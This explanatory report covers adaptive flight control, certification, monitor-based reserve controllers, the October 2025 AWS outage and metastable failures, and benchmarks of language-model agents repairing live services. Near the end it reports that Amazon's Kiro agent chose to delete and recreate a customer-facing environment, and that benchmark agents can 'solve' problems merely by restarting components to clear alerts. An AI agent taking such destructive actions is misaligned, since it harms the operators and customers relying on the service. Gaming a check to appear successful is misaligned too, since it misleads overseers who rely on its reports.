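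Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". The proof of infinite gain is rigorous, but it covers one part of the loop. They called the remaining step, from growing gain to an unstable aircraft, somewhat heuristic and supported it with simulations. How long the drift takes depends on the specific values involved, and a flight may end before it matters. When the paper appeared in a journal in 1985, the editor wrote that it had "spurred much discussion" for years, and the journal printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström after it. According to a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), researchers then developed a series of modifications to counteract the instabilities and, much later, adaptive controllers with guaranteed margins.

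### The remedies and what they cost

The simplest modification is leakage, which continually drains a little from the gain. In the example, the update law becomes

k′ = x² − 0.01k

The gain now settles where learning and leakage balance, at k(k − 1)² = 100, which gives k ≈ 5.3, far below the danger point. The controller is less accurate, however. The deviation stays at 0.23, about 3.5 times what the drifting controller reached before it failed. If the disturbance disappears, the original law would bring the deviation to zero, but with leakage k falls until it only just equals a, and the deviation settles at 0.1. A disturbance a little over six times as strong would still push the gain past the limit.

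A dead zone switches learning off when the deviation is small. With a threshold of 0.2, k − a stops at 5 after about 42 seconds, and the deviation remains at 0.2. This works only if the designer knows roughly how large the disturbances will be. With the same threshold, a steady push of more than about 3 would keep the deviation above 0.2 until the gain became dangerous.

Projection sets a hard limit on the learned number. With a ceiling of k = 10, the gain stops rising after about four minutes and the deviation stays at 0.11. The designer must know beforehand that 10 is high enough to control the aircraft and low enough to be safe. If damage raised a above 10, the controller would reach its ceiling and lose control of the aircraft. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved that a form of projection can keep an adaptive controller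 robust despite unmodelled dynamics, provided that the aircraft behaves linearly, it does not change over time, and all its relevant motions can be measured. Those conditions exclude much of what happens when an aircraft loses part of a wing.

Damping and projection reduce accuracy, which Nguyen calls a "fundamental design trade-off". Faster learning involves a similar trade-off because it makes the system less tolerant of delay. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a newer design, L1 adaptive control, that separates learning speed from robustness, so the system can learn as fast as the hardware permits.

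Persistent excitation addresses a different problem, which is how to learn the right values at all. Suppose the controller in the example has k = 11 and the deviation holds steady at 0.1. An aircraft with a = 1 and a push of 1 would produce that reading, but so would one with a = 6 and a push of 0.5. Waiting longer would not distinguish them. If the controller adds a small movement, the two aircraft respond differently, and an indirect controller can identify which one it is controlling.

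A controller that flies well gets little information to learn from, because its commands hardly change. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues describe how sensor noise still makes the aircraft appear to move. The learning algorithm fits this apparent motion to the tiny changes in command, and its estimates decay towards zero. Engineers can keep the controls moving slightly, which makes the flight less steady, or turn off learning while the error is small. Jacklin and colleagues consider both fixes very hard to verify.

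### A neural network flies an F-15

NASA put several of these remedies into an aircraft. In 2006, according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, its engineers let a neural network learn in real time on a heavily modified F-15 with canards, which are extra control surfaces ahead of the wings. A conventional controller was designed to make the aircraft follow a reference model, and the network added corrections when the aircraft deviated from it. The network was a weighted sum of measured signals, and it learned by changing the weights. Slides by Bosworth, a NASA engineer, show seven weights for the pitch axis, so the network was tiny by present standards.

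The update law had dead zones on its inputs, limits on the weights, and a leakage term that pulled each weight back in proportion to its size. The network ran on a research computer with no duplicate, alongside the plane's ordinary flight controls, so disengaging it returned the pilot to a system that did not learn. Jacklin describes another safeguard from NASA's aviation safety work, the Confidence Tool, which statistically estimates how reliable the network's output is while the network is learning.

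The engineers simulated two failures by altering the control software in flight. In one, they changed how strongly the canards responded to the angle of the airflow, which made the plane less stable. In the other, they froze one side of the moving tail. A pitch command then moved only the other side, so the plane rolled as its nose rose. Pilots flew in formation and tracked another aircraft, with and without the network, and scored the handling on a standard scale. NASA aimed to improve the handling by one full level.

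Learning made the destabilised aircraft more stable, in line with the aim of better survivability that Bosworth set out in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. Results with the frozen tail were mixed. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) tested whether the network could separate roll from pitch again and restore good tracking of the reference model. The pitch response generally improved, but they also found a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot and the controls keep correcting each other, slightly too late each time.

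That result matters for certification because a pilot also adapts. The stability proof above does not include a pilot, and the network corrected only for the difference between the aircraft and its model. Nguyen cites the F-15 oscillations as evidence that engineers cannot finish developing adaptive control without accounting for the pilot.

NASA later equipped an F/A-18 for similar experiments. Its research computer carried a copy of the plane's production control laws, which engineers ran in flight and compared with the standard flight computer to check that the research computer itself did not impair how the plane flew. The software offered five combinations of simulated control-surface failures and four levels of simulated wing damage. The engineers chose scenarios that were difficult but still controllable. This is sensible with a pilot on board, but it means such flights test how well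 a controller copes with damage that engineers had anticipated and judged survivable.

### Learning to fly from nothing

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology went further and gave their controller no description of the aircraft. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, report 21 trials on a Cessna Citation II business jet in November 2022 and August 2023. CS-25 is the European certification category for large aeroplanes.

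Reinforcement learning means learning by trial which actions lead to low cost, in this case a small gap between the commanded and the actual rate of rotation. Each trial began from a blank state:

1. For about 20 to 25 seconds, the software moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and recorded what the plane did. From this it estimated how a small change in each control alters the motion.
2. It then used those estimates to predict the total future cost of its present way of flying, and changed its commands to reduce that cost.
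3. Finally it followed a series of commands. In the earlier trials the engineers froze the learned numbers at this stage. In the later ones all three activities ran at once, so that learning continued during the manoeuvre.

A small, continual sine-wave movement of the controls supplied the persistent excitation.

Konatala and colleagues marked five of the 21 trials as failures, four of them among the eight flown in 2022. In two of the failures, the software had learned some of its estimates with the wrong sign, which in effect reversed the predicted response of the aircraft's nose to the elevator. They also recorded inverted commands in one of these two trials. These failures illustrate Nguyen's warning that "incorrect learning is worse than no learning at all". In another failed trial, the aircraft left level flight after a learning phase that was too short.

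The last eleven trials, all with continuous learning, succeeded. They included flights with the landing gear down and with the flaps at 15 and 40 degrees, though the response oscillated slightly at 40. The learned numbers differed between configurations in ways that made physical sense, which suggests that the software was learning real properties of the aircraft.

These tests do not show recovery from a failure in flight. The pilots set the flaps or gear and trimmed the plane before engaging the controller, which then went through its learning phases again. A plane that has just lost part of its tail may not have 20 seconds for that learning. The software also controlled only one axis at a time and took its commands from a program, so the flights could not reproduce the pilot interaction that caused problems on the F-15. The tests do show that online learning can control a real business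 jet at 2,000 to 3,650 metres, and that it can also learn the wrong thing in flight.

### What a certifier would need to know

In the United States, developers of civil flight software normally follow the DO-178 standard, which the FAA recognises. Under it, they write requirements, a plan for verifying them, and tests with stated pass and fail criteria. Jacklin reviewed 25 topics in DO-178B, the version then in force, and judged six harder for adaptive systems than for conventional ones. These were the certification plan, the performance requirements, the detailed software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases and the development records.

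The first difficulty in setting requirements is how to measure safety. For a fixed controller, engineers calculate how far the gain could rise, or how much extra delay the loop could tolerate, before it became unstable. Jacklin argues that these margins lose their meaning when the controller keeps changing its own gain. In the example above, the margin at any moment is 15.2 − (k − a), and it shrinks throughout a flight on which nothing seems wrong. Calculating it requires knowing a and the lags, which the designer did not know.

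A tester would also like to check that the software has learned the right weights, but often there is no single right set, since different sets can produce the same output. Jacklin and colleagues add that the outcome may depend on where the learning starts, and that a controller restarted in flight will not start from the conditions used in the tests. They accept another engineer's point that learning software will behave identically if given identical inputs and an identical starting state. This weakens the objection that such software is unpredictable by nature, but nobody can supply a complete list of the inputs and starting states.

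Simulation helps, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of quantities varied. Testing five values for each of three quantities takes 125 runs, while ten quantities take nearly ten million. Regulators may want failure rates below one in a billion. Jacklin describes a NASA program that finds dangerous cases without trying every combination, by searching for the direction in which stability falls fastest, but it cannot show that no faults remain.

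Designers of critical flight software often guard against faults by having two differently written programs do the same job and comparing the answers. Jacklin notes that two learning controllers could take different routes to the same end state and disagree along the way, so a disagreement would no longer indicate a fault.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues looked beyond flight control to the software that would make a pilot's decisions on unmanned aircraft, and identified gaps for each kind of algorithm. Wilkinson and colleagues instead worked through one example of an adaptive controller in detail. They concluded that testing alone could not certify it, because the numbers it learns can take infinitely many values, and a tester who does not know what it has learned cannot say what output to expect.

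They proposed moving much of the work from testing to mathematical analysis, starting with safety objectives for the whole system. Designers would have to show that learning is stable, and monitors would confirm this in flight. The system should learn only when appropriate, switch in and out without a jolt, and avoid adapting to noise. Each learned number would have a verified range and a fallback if it went outside it.

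Wilkinson and colleagues thought this could fit within existing rules without major change, but they listed two necessary techniques that did not exist. One would sort the infinite range of learned states into a manageable number of classes, and the other would measure how much of that range the checks had covered. Without them, a developer could follow the proposed process and not know when to stop checking.

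Regulators also treat learning before release differently from learning in use. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its guidance on machine learning to models that finish training before they enter service. An FAA roadmap from the same year distinguished "learned" systems, which stay fixed, from "learning" ones, which keep changing and need a different kind of assurance.

### A trusted controller in reserve

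Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, attributed the difficulty to the structure of these systems. An adaptive controller's two components, the ordinary controller and the mechanism that adjusts it, share one control task and can interfere with each other. In the F-15, the network changed the behaviour that the conventional controller was responding to, and that controller's response in turn changed the errors that the network learned from.

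One way to reason about such a pair is to let the argument for each half rely on the other. The controller keeps the aircraft stable if the adjustments are small, and the adjustments stay small if the aircraft is stable. This reasoning is circular, and Rushby suggests breaking the circle with a monitor that forces the adjustments to be small.

The fallback design mentioned earlier, in which a certified controller takes over from an untrusted one at set limits, separates the two more fully. Rushby calls it the Simplex architecture and credits it to Lui Sha. A monitor tracks the value of a Lyapunov function, and the switch happens when that value reaches its limit.

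The earlier example, without its lags, shows what this guarantees if the deviation must never exceed 1, the disturbance is never stronger than 1, and a is 1. The certified controller uses a fixed gain of 5. At the limit, under the strongest outward disturbance, x′ = 1 − 5 + 1 = −3, so this controller always brings the aircraft back. The learning controller may push with a force of up to 5 in either direction, and the monitor checks ten times a second. In the worst case, the learning controller pushes the wrong way with full force just after a check, and the deviation grows from 0.33 to about 1 before the next one. The guardrail therefore has to be set at 0.33.

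With the rail in that place, the guarantee does not depend on what the learning controller has learned, so nobody has to inspect its weights or prove that it converges. This is a large improvement over the X-15, where the pilot had to disengage the adaptive system himself. But the guarantee covers only the limit on the deviation. It would still hold if the learning controller flew badly inside the rail, or hit the rail so often that the certified controller did most of the flying. It also holds only if the sensors are correct and the aircraft still matches the certified controller's model.

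That last assumption fails in the emergencies for which many engineers wanted adaptive control. Suppose damage raises a from 1 to 6. A learning controller that had raised its gain to 15 could still pull the aircraft back from a deviation of 0.33. But at that point the monitor replaces it with the certified controller, whose gain of 5 is now too low, and the deviation grows.

The system could drop the guardrail when the aircraft is damaged, but something would have to detect the damage. Rushby thinks an automatic switch would be impossible to certify, and he expects that pilots would never use a manual one. He also doubts that anyone can write a useful specification of damage. A designer would have to say which part of which surface might fail, and whether it would break off cleanly or be left flapping. Supporters of adaptive control often cite two airliner accidents, one after a loss of hydraulics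 and one after a rudder jammed hard over. In both cases, Rushby would have preferred a better aeroplane to adaptive control.

Rushby does see a use for Simplex in ordinary flight. Conventional aircraft may need as many as 30 sets of gains for different speeds, heights and weights, and engineers have to certify each set and the transitions between them. If a learning controller provided the efficiency and smoothness, the certified controllers would only need to be safe, so a few crude ones might be enough.

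## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025: automatic repair that prolonged a failure

Engineers would trust the reserve controller in Rushby's aircraft design because it is simple and does not learn. The automation behind the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025 did not learn either, but followed fixed rules that engineers had written to keep services running through faults. Those rules caused the outage, and similar rules prolonged it for hours after people had corrected the original error.

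Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing from data centres grouped into regions. The outage began in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day. Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 a.m., so more than eleven and a half of the fourteen and a half hours came after the first fault had ended.

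### One Planner and three Enactors

A program that needs DynamoDB first looks up the service's name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns the numeric addresses of load balancers that can take the request. A service of this size has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, and machines fail or join all the time, so software has to keep the records current.

AWS divided that software into two parts, the Planner and the Enactor. The Planner monitors the health and capacity of the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan. The plan lists the load balancers that should serve each endpoint (a name that customers connect to) and their shares of the traffic. An Enactor takes the latest plan and writes it into DNS. In the MAPE-K loop, the Planner would monitor, analyse and plan, and the Enactor would execute. AWS ran three Enactors, each in a separate group of data centres,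 so that updates could continue if one failed.

The Enactors worked independently, and two safeguards were meant to keep them from interfering with each other. Each write to an endpoint was a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. An Enactor also checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but only once, before working through the whole list of endpoints.

### How the address record came to be empty

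The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events is the one AWS gives.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than plan 99, and starts work. It has to retry its update on several endpoints and falls far behind.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans and reaches number 110.
3. Enactor B quickly applies plan 110 to every endpoint. DynamoDB's main regional address is now correct.
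4. B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At the same moment, A finally reaches the regional address and writes plan 100 over plan 110. A's check is out of date by now, so it does not prevent this.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is old. That plan is now in use, so every address in the record disappears with it.
6. The deletion leaves the system in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor can apply any later plan.

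Engineers traced the problem to DNS at 12:38 a.m. and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m. They had to restore them by hand because the automation could not get past step 6.

A's retries, B's cleanup and the use of three Enactors all had sensible purposes. The weakness was the gap between checking a plan's age and writing the plan. Each transaction guaranteed that a write was complete, but not that the plan was recent. Repeating the age check inside each transaction would have stopped A at step 4. Like the online shop's double order of servers, the fault appears only when events happen in a particular order.

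### Repairs that added to the damage

The next failure was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical machine. The lease is a temporary record that the program controls the machine, and the program must check in with the machine every few minutes to keep its lease. These checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases began to expire at 11:48 p.m. Virtual servers already running carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

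When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 a.m., the manager began renewing the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS called this a "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. The manager had restored all the leases by 5:28 a.m.

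By then a backlog of network settings had built up, which left many new virtual servers without a working connection when they started. A separate system tests the load balancers and the servers behind them, and withdraws anything that fails. It put new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so some healthy equipment failed a test, was withdrawn, and returned to service when it passed the next one. This constant switching overloaded the testing system, and its late results triggered an automatic failover that withdrew capacity from whole groups of data centres. Some applications were left with too little capacity, and their customers' connections failed.

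Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. All the healthy equipment could then return to service, which ended the connection errors. The engineers switched the failover back on at 2:09 p.m.

Other repair rules did similar damage. When credentials expired on machines running Redshift, a data-analysis service, its automation tried to replace the machines. EC2 could not supply replacements, so the affected clusters stayed in a "modifying" state and could not process queries, some of them until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October. The customer support site moved to another region as designed. It was also designed to bypass an account-checking component if it did not respond, but the component returned invalid responses instead, so the site locked out legitimate users.

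These systems drifted from their purpose of keeping services available by following fixed repair rules, without learning anything or acquiring a new goal. A failed health check is a proxy for a broken machine, and it became a poor one when network settings arrived late. The systems kept acting on failed checks, much as the X-15's gain changer kept raising the gain when it could no longer detect the oscillation.

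### What Amazon changed

AWS announced these measures:

- It disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race and added protection against applying incorrect plans.
- For load balancers, it is adding "velocity control", which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks trigger a failover.
- For EC2, it is building tests that exercise the recovery of leases, in addition to its existing tests at large scale.
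- It will improve the limits on incoming work in the system that distributes EC2's network settings, so that less work gets in when the queue is long.

Velocity control limits how many nodes can be removed, which may leave a few failed nodes in service but makes false alarms less likely to bring down the whole application. Suppose a load balancer has twelve nodes and needs eight to carry its traffic. If false alarms affect six, a rule with no limit removes all six and the application fails. A rule that may remove at most three leaves nine in service, and customers notice nothing. But if four nodes have really failed, the limited rule leaves one of them in service, and about one connection in nine goes to a dead machine. The limit makes sense when false alarms tend to arrive together, as they did that morning. It also gives people time to work out whether the machines or the checks are at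 fault.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

The collapse of the leases fits the pattern of a metastable failure, which Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) described and named in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In their definition, quoted by the AWS engineer Brooker (2021) in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, a trigger pushes a system into a bad state "that persists even when the trigger is removed". A sustaining effect inside the system keeps it there. Bronson and colleagues regard this effect as the root cause, because many different triggers can set it off. For the leases, the trigger was the loss of DynamoDB and the sustaining effect was the queue of repeated attempts.

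The empty address record is a different sort of failure, since it was damaged data and no load was sustaining it. The health checks are harder to classify. Network delays had started a self-reinforcing loop in them. Engineers broke the loop at 9:36 a.m., an hour before the delays returned to normal, so nobody can tell whether it would have continued after that.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports for the pattern. They studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, and attributed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade to such failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports. Engineers' errors, including hidden bugs, triggered about 45%, and load spikes triggered about 35%. The longest failure lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, operators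 recovered by shedding load (deliberately refusing or slowing some work).

Many reports contained few details, so these counts rest on judgement, and Huang and colleagues marked some cases as only plausibly metastable. Organisations mostly publish reports on serious outages, so the sample can't show how common metastable failures are among all faults.

Operators often run systems in which this can happen, because doing so is cheaper. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, lets the service take 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

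Brooker points out that adding retries lowers the daily error rate that engineers watch but can also turn a small outage into a lasting one.

Retries can also cause an automatic scaling loop to add too much capacity. *RetryGuard* (2025) describes a test in which a small AWS program wrote to DynamoDB using AWS's default retry settings. DynamoDB adjusted its capacity to the measured rate of requests but took nearly 20 minutes to settle. Meanwhile, the program retried rejected requests, and delays rose by up to 2,000%. DynamoDB settled at a capacity of 448 requests a second, although the work needed only 383, because the measured rate included retries.

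### Why a long queue never recovers

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A server handles 10 requests a second, and clients normally send 5. A client waits 5 seconds for an answer, then gives up and tries again, up to five times. For ten minutes the clients send 15 new requests a second, then go back to 5.

During the surge the queue fills to its limit. The time a request then spends waiting is

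wait = queue length / requests handled per second

With a limit of 150, the wait is 150/10 = 15 seconds. Every client gives up after 5, but the server does not know this and still works through the abandoned requests. It is fully busy and produces nothing that anyone is waiting for. Since every attempt fails, each request turns into six, one original and five retries. When the surge ends, the server therefore receives

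5 × 6 = 30 requests a second

which is three times what it can handle. The queue stays full, so the next requests also time out. The normal load, which once used half the server's capacity, now keeps it down indefinitely.

With a limit of 35, the wait is 3.5 seconds. The server rejects requests beyond the limit, so many clients fail during the surge, but every accepted request is answered in time. After the surge, the server completes 10 useful requests a second and only 5 new ones arrive, so the backlog, including clients waiting to retry, shrinks by at least 5 a second until it is gone.

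The longer queue is therefore the dangerous one, even though it turns fewer requests away. On these averages, the tipping point is a queue of 50, where the wait equals the timeout. To rescue a server whose queue of 150 is full, an operator would have to empty the queue or cut new requests below 10/6, or about 1.7, a second. AWS's engineers did something similar at 4:14 a.m. when they limited incoming work and restarted machines.

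A smaller cut in load is sometimes enough. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server with the same capacity, a load of 9.5 requests a second, a timeout of 9 seconds and three retries. A spike filled the queue to about 100 requests, making the wait only slightly longer than the timeout. The queue was still full ten minutes after the spike ended, but reducing the load to 8 requests a second cleared it quickly.

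In *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) used a simplified model of how work flows through a system to prove that getting stuck like this requires a feedback loop. In their smallest example, a server handles 3 requests per round, and when more than 4 are in the queue, the waiting requests generate up to 3 copies per round. A burst of 8 requests drains away. After a burst of 10, the queue settles at 7 because 3 requests leave and 3 copies arrive in every round, even if clients send nothing more. Engineers can use the proof to decide where to look, but not every loop they find is dangerous, since an ordinary queue without retries also contains a loop in this model and never gets stuck.

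### Predicting the failure before it happens

Real services have too many settings for engineers to test every combination under load. Isaacs and colleagues therefore use a chain of models, each slower and more realistic than the last:

1. A probability model tracks only two numbers, the length of the queue and the count of requests waiting to retry. From each pair it calculates where the system will most likely move next. A map of these movements takes milliseconds to draw.
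2. A simulation follows individual requests, timers and retries, and takes minutes.
3. An emulator runs on real cloud machines and networks but sleeps for a set time instead of doing the service's work. It takes hours.
4. A stress test puts load on the real service.

For the example with a limit of 150, the map showed a tipping point at a queue of about 40 with at least 30 requests waiting to retry. Beyond it, both numbers tend to grow. This point is slightly below the hand calculation because the model includes retries and chance. The simulation confirmed that the server with the 150 limit got stuck and the one with 35 recovered. The emulator also reproduced the stuck state, but retries made up a 20% higher share of requests than in the simulation, which Isaacs and colleagues had not yet explained.

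The first model is the least exact, and its errors grow as retries multiply. Alvaro and colleagues later corrected it with data from short simulations and used it to estimate how long a stuck service would take to recover. They report that models of three or fewer servers could reproduce many of the problems seen in practice, within hours instead of weeks. But the models cover only the parts that somebody has thought to describe. In May 2025, five months before the lease manager collapsed, Isaacs and colleagues, most of them AWS employees, wrote that they were already applying the method to existing AWS services, with the aim of ruling out such failures.

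Isaacs and colleagues also defend automatic repair, writing that timeouts, retries, health checks and similar mechanisms prevent or limit "the vast majority of failures in the public cloud". They give no figures, and as employees of a large cloud company they have an interest in the claim. It is still plausible, because a retry that succeeds leaves no incident report. AWS also switched its automatic failover back on the same afternoon, so it evidently judged the service safer with it than without it.

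### Language-model agents on call

Some companies now sell language-model agents that diagnose and repair faults in running services, a job known as site reliability engineering. Unlike the Enactors, these agents can work out responses that nobody prepared. Researchers have begun to measure how often these responses work.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, broke live test applications in 90 ways and asked agents to explain each failure and then fix it. Depending on the agent and its model, the diagnosis was right in 38% to 73% of runs and the fix worked in 40% to 79%. The best performer, Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6, got both right in 60.7% of runs. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, that rate fell to 53.7%. Agents tended to focus on the first anomaly they found, even if it had nothing to do with the failure.

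On 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked, Claude Code's combined score fell to 28.2%. It scored higher on the same 13 with the added disturbances, at 48.7%, so results from so few problems are unstable. Some of these problems were metastable failures. One combined a 50-millisecond timeout with 30 retries, then briefly overloaded the processors. Agents reliably found the fault in the application, but none identified both of the interacting causes. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

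When an agent's diagnosis was wrong, its fix still worked 22% to 62% of the time. Some agents corrected themselves after noticing that the failure persisted. Others applied a familiar remedy to a familiar symptom without understanding the cause. Such remedies can be graded as successful even when the defect remains. Clark and colleagues report that in ITBench, an older benchmark, a program that only kept restarting components could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems by clearing the alert. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) also criticises existing benchmarks for toy software and simple checks, and proposes testing whether the repaired system works under sustained load.

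Real faults also overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of a running application for 90 minutes and injected about sixty faults, with roughly six active at a time. Every two minutes the agent could read the alerts and act. Linking a fault to the right alerts, locating its cause and repairing it each earned a third of the credit, so an agent that diagnosed everything and repaired nothing would score 66.7 out of 100. The best of ten methods scored 41.3, and agents almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active. The test was deliberately harsh, however. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and Tian and colleagues did not intend the pace to match a typical hour in production.

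In this test, a layer separate from the agents checked the target of each change, limited what an agent could do in one turn and recorded forbidden operations. A single attempt at a forbidden operation halved the score for the whole run. Like AWS's velocity control, this layer does not depend on the agent reasoning correctly.

The best-documented dispute over such an agent in real operations also concerns Amazon. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an AWS system used by customers had been down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon confirmed to Reuters that there had been an interruption (Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh). It affected Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of two regions in mainland China.

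Amazon disputes the cause and blames user error, a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it rejects as "entirely false" the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

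The two accounts agree on the main point, that someone gave an agent enough access to cause the damage. Amazon is right that a person with that access could have done the same. But Kiro's choice to delete the environment still matters, because permissions don't determine which of the permitted actions an agent will choose. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, which slows down both people and agents.

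A person in the loop does not catch every error. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the company's statement that only one involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The agent, like the delayed Enactor, had relied on outdated information, and the engineer did not catch the mistake. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that a senior executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

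## An underwater vehicle that checks its own changes while it runs

Amazon's Enactors checked whether a plan was recent, but not whether customers could still reach DynamoDB once it took effect. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2018) presents ENTRUST, a method for building a managing system that works out the effects of a change before making it. The method was tested on a simulated underwater survey vehicle. ENTRUST picks from prepared options, as the online shop's loop does, and does not learn new behaviour. But it accepts an option only if a calculation shows that the option meets the requirements. It also records each result in a written argument that the system is fit for use, part of which engineers leave blank until the vehicle is running.

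### Three sensors and four requirements

The vehicle carries three sensors that all measure the same thing, such as salinity or water temperature. In good condition, sensor 1 takes 5 measurements a second and uses 3 joules for each. Sensors 2 and 3 each take 4 a second, using 2.4 and 2.1 joules per measurement respectively. Only some measurements are accurate enough to use, and the share depends on the vehicle's speed. Operators cannot stay in contact during a mission, so the managing system has to deal with a failing sensor by itself. It can switch sensors on or off and change the speed.

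Calinescu and colleagues set four requirements:

- The vehicle should take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres surveyed.
- Its sensors should use no more than 120 joules per 10 metres.
- Among the options that satisfy both limits, it should use the cheapest. In the main example, the cost is the energy in joules per 10 metres plus 200 divided by the speed in metres per second.
- If the managing system finds no suitable option within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's rate, the vehicle must stop and wait.

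A slow vehicle spends longer on each 10 metres, so it collects more measurements and uses more energy. Both parts of the cost function fall as the vehicle speeds up, so for any set of sensors, the best speed is the fastest one that still yields 20 accurate measurements. At that speed the vehicle only just meets its measurement requirement, which leaves little room for error in the calculation.

Stopping is a cruder fallback than switching to a reserve controller, as Lui Sha's Simplex design does. At 5 metres per second, the highest speed in the main example, the vehicle travels 10 metres before the deadline. An aircraft could not use this fallback, but a survey vehicle that stops usually loses only time.

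### Markov models and how to check them

ENTRUST uses a Markov model to predict the effect of an option. This kind of model lists the states a system can be in and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to the others. Those probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it.

Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, use a fruit-picking robot as an example. The robot gets into position with probability 0.9, and otherwise the attempt ends. Suppose that picking then fails with probability 0.3, and that after a failure the robot returns to the start with probability 0.8 or else gives up. Let S be the probability that it eventually picks the fruit. From the start, it has to reach its position and then either succeed at once or fail, retry and succeed later:

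S = 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × S)

This gives S = 0.63/0.784, or about 0.804. One equation covers every possible history, even though the robot could retry any number of times.

A probabilistic model checker is a program that writes and solves such equations for models with thousands or millions of states. The user states a requirement in a formal language, for example that the probability of eventually reaching "success" is at least 0.8, and the checker calculates whether the model satisfies it. The model here passes, but if picking failed 31% of the time instead of 30%, S would be 0.799 and the model would fail. The answer is exact for the input numbers, apart from small computing errors, and can depend heavily on them.

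The vehicle's model also includes time, so it uses rates as well as probabilities. At a rate of 4 measurements a second, the chance of a measurement in any hundredth of a second is about 4%. Each sensor has a small model with seven states, such as switched off, ready, or having just taken an accurate measurement. The checker, a widely used program called PRISM, calculates the expected number of accurate measurements and the expected joules used for measuring and switching in the time the vehicle needs to travel 10 metres.

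### What happens when a sensor slows down

In the main example, the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on. Sensor 3 then drops from 4 measurements a second to 1, and the loop responds as follows:

1. The monitor receives the new rate and puts it into the model.
2. PRISM checks every option. There are seven ways to have at least one sensor on and 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second, which makes 147 options.
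3. The analyser discards the options that break the measurement or energy limit and picks the cheapest of the rest. This is sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second.
4. The planner puts the steps in order, and the executor carries them out. It switches sensor 1 on, switches sensor 3 off, and then raises the speed.
5. ENTRUST adds the new configuration and the evidence for it to the written argument.

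PRISM predicted 21 accurate measurements per 10 metres for the chosen option, and a hand calculation supports this. At 3.2 metres per second, the vehicle covers 10 metres in 3.125 seconds. Two sensors that together take 9 measurements a second would produce about 28 in that time, and three quarters of these would have to be accurate to reach 21. At 3.4 metres per second, the same share would give about 19.8, which is just too few.

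### An argument with blanks in it

Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and air traffic control often expect an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on something checkable, such as a test report or a proof. For the vehicle, the main claim is that it satisfies its requirements. The smaller claims are that it meets each requirement in its current configuration, that the managing system can find a new configuration, and that the software has no errors.

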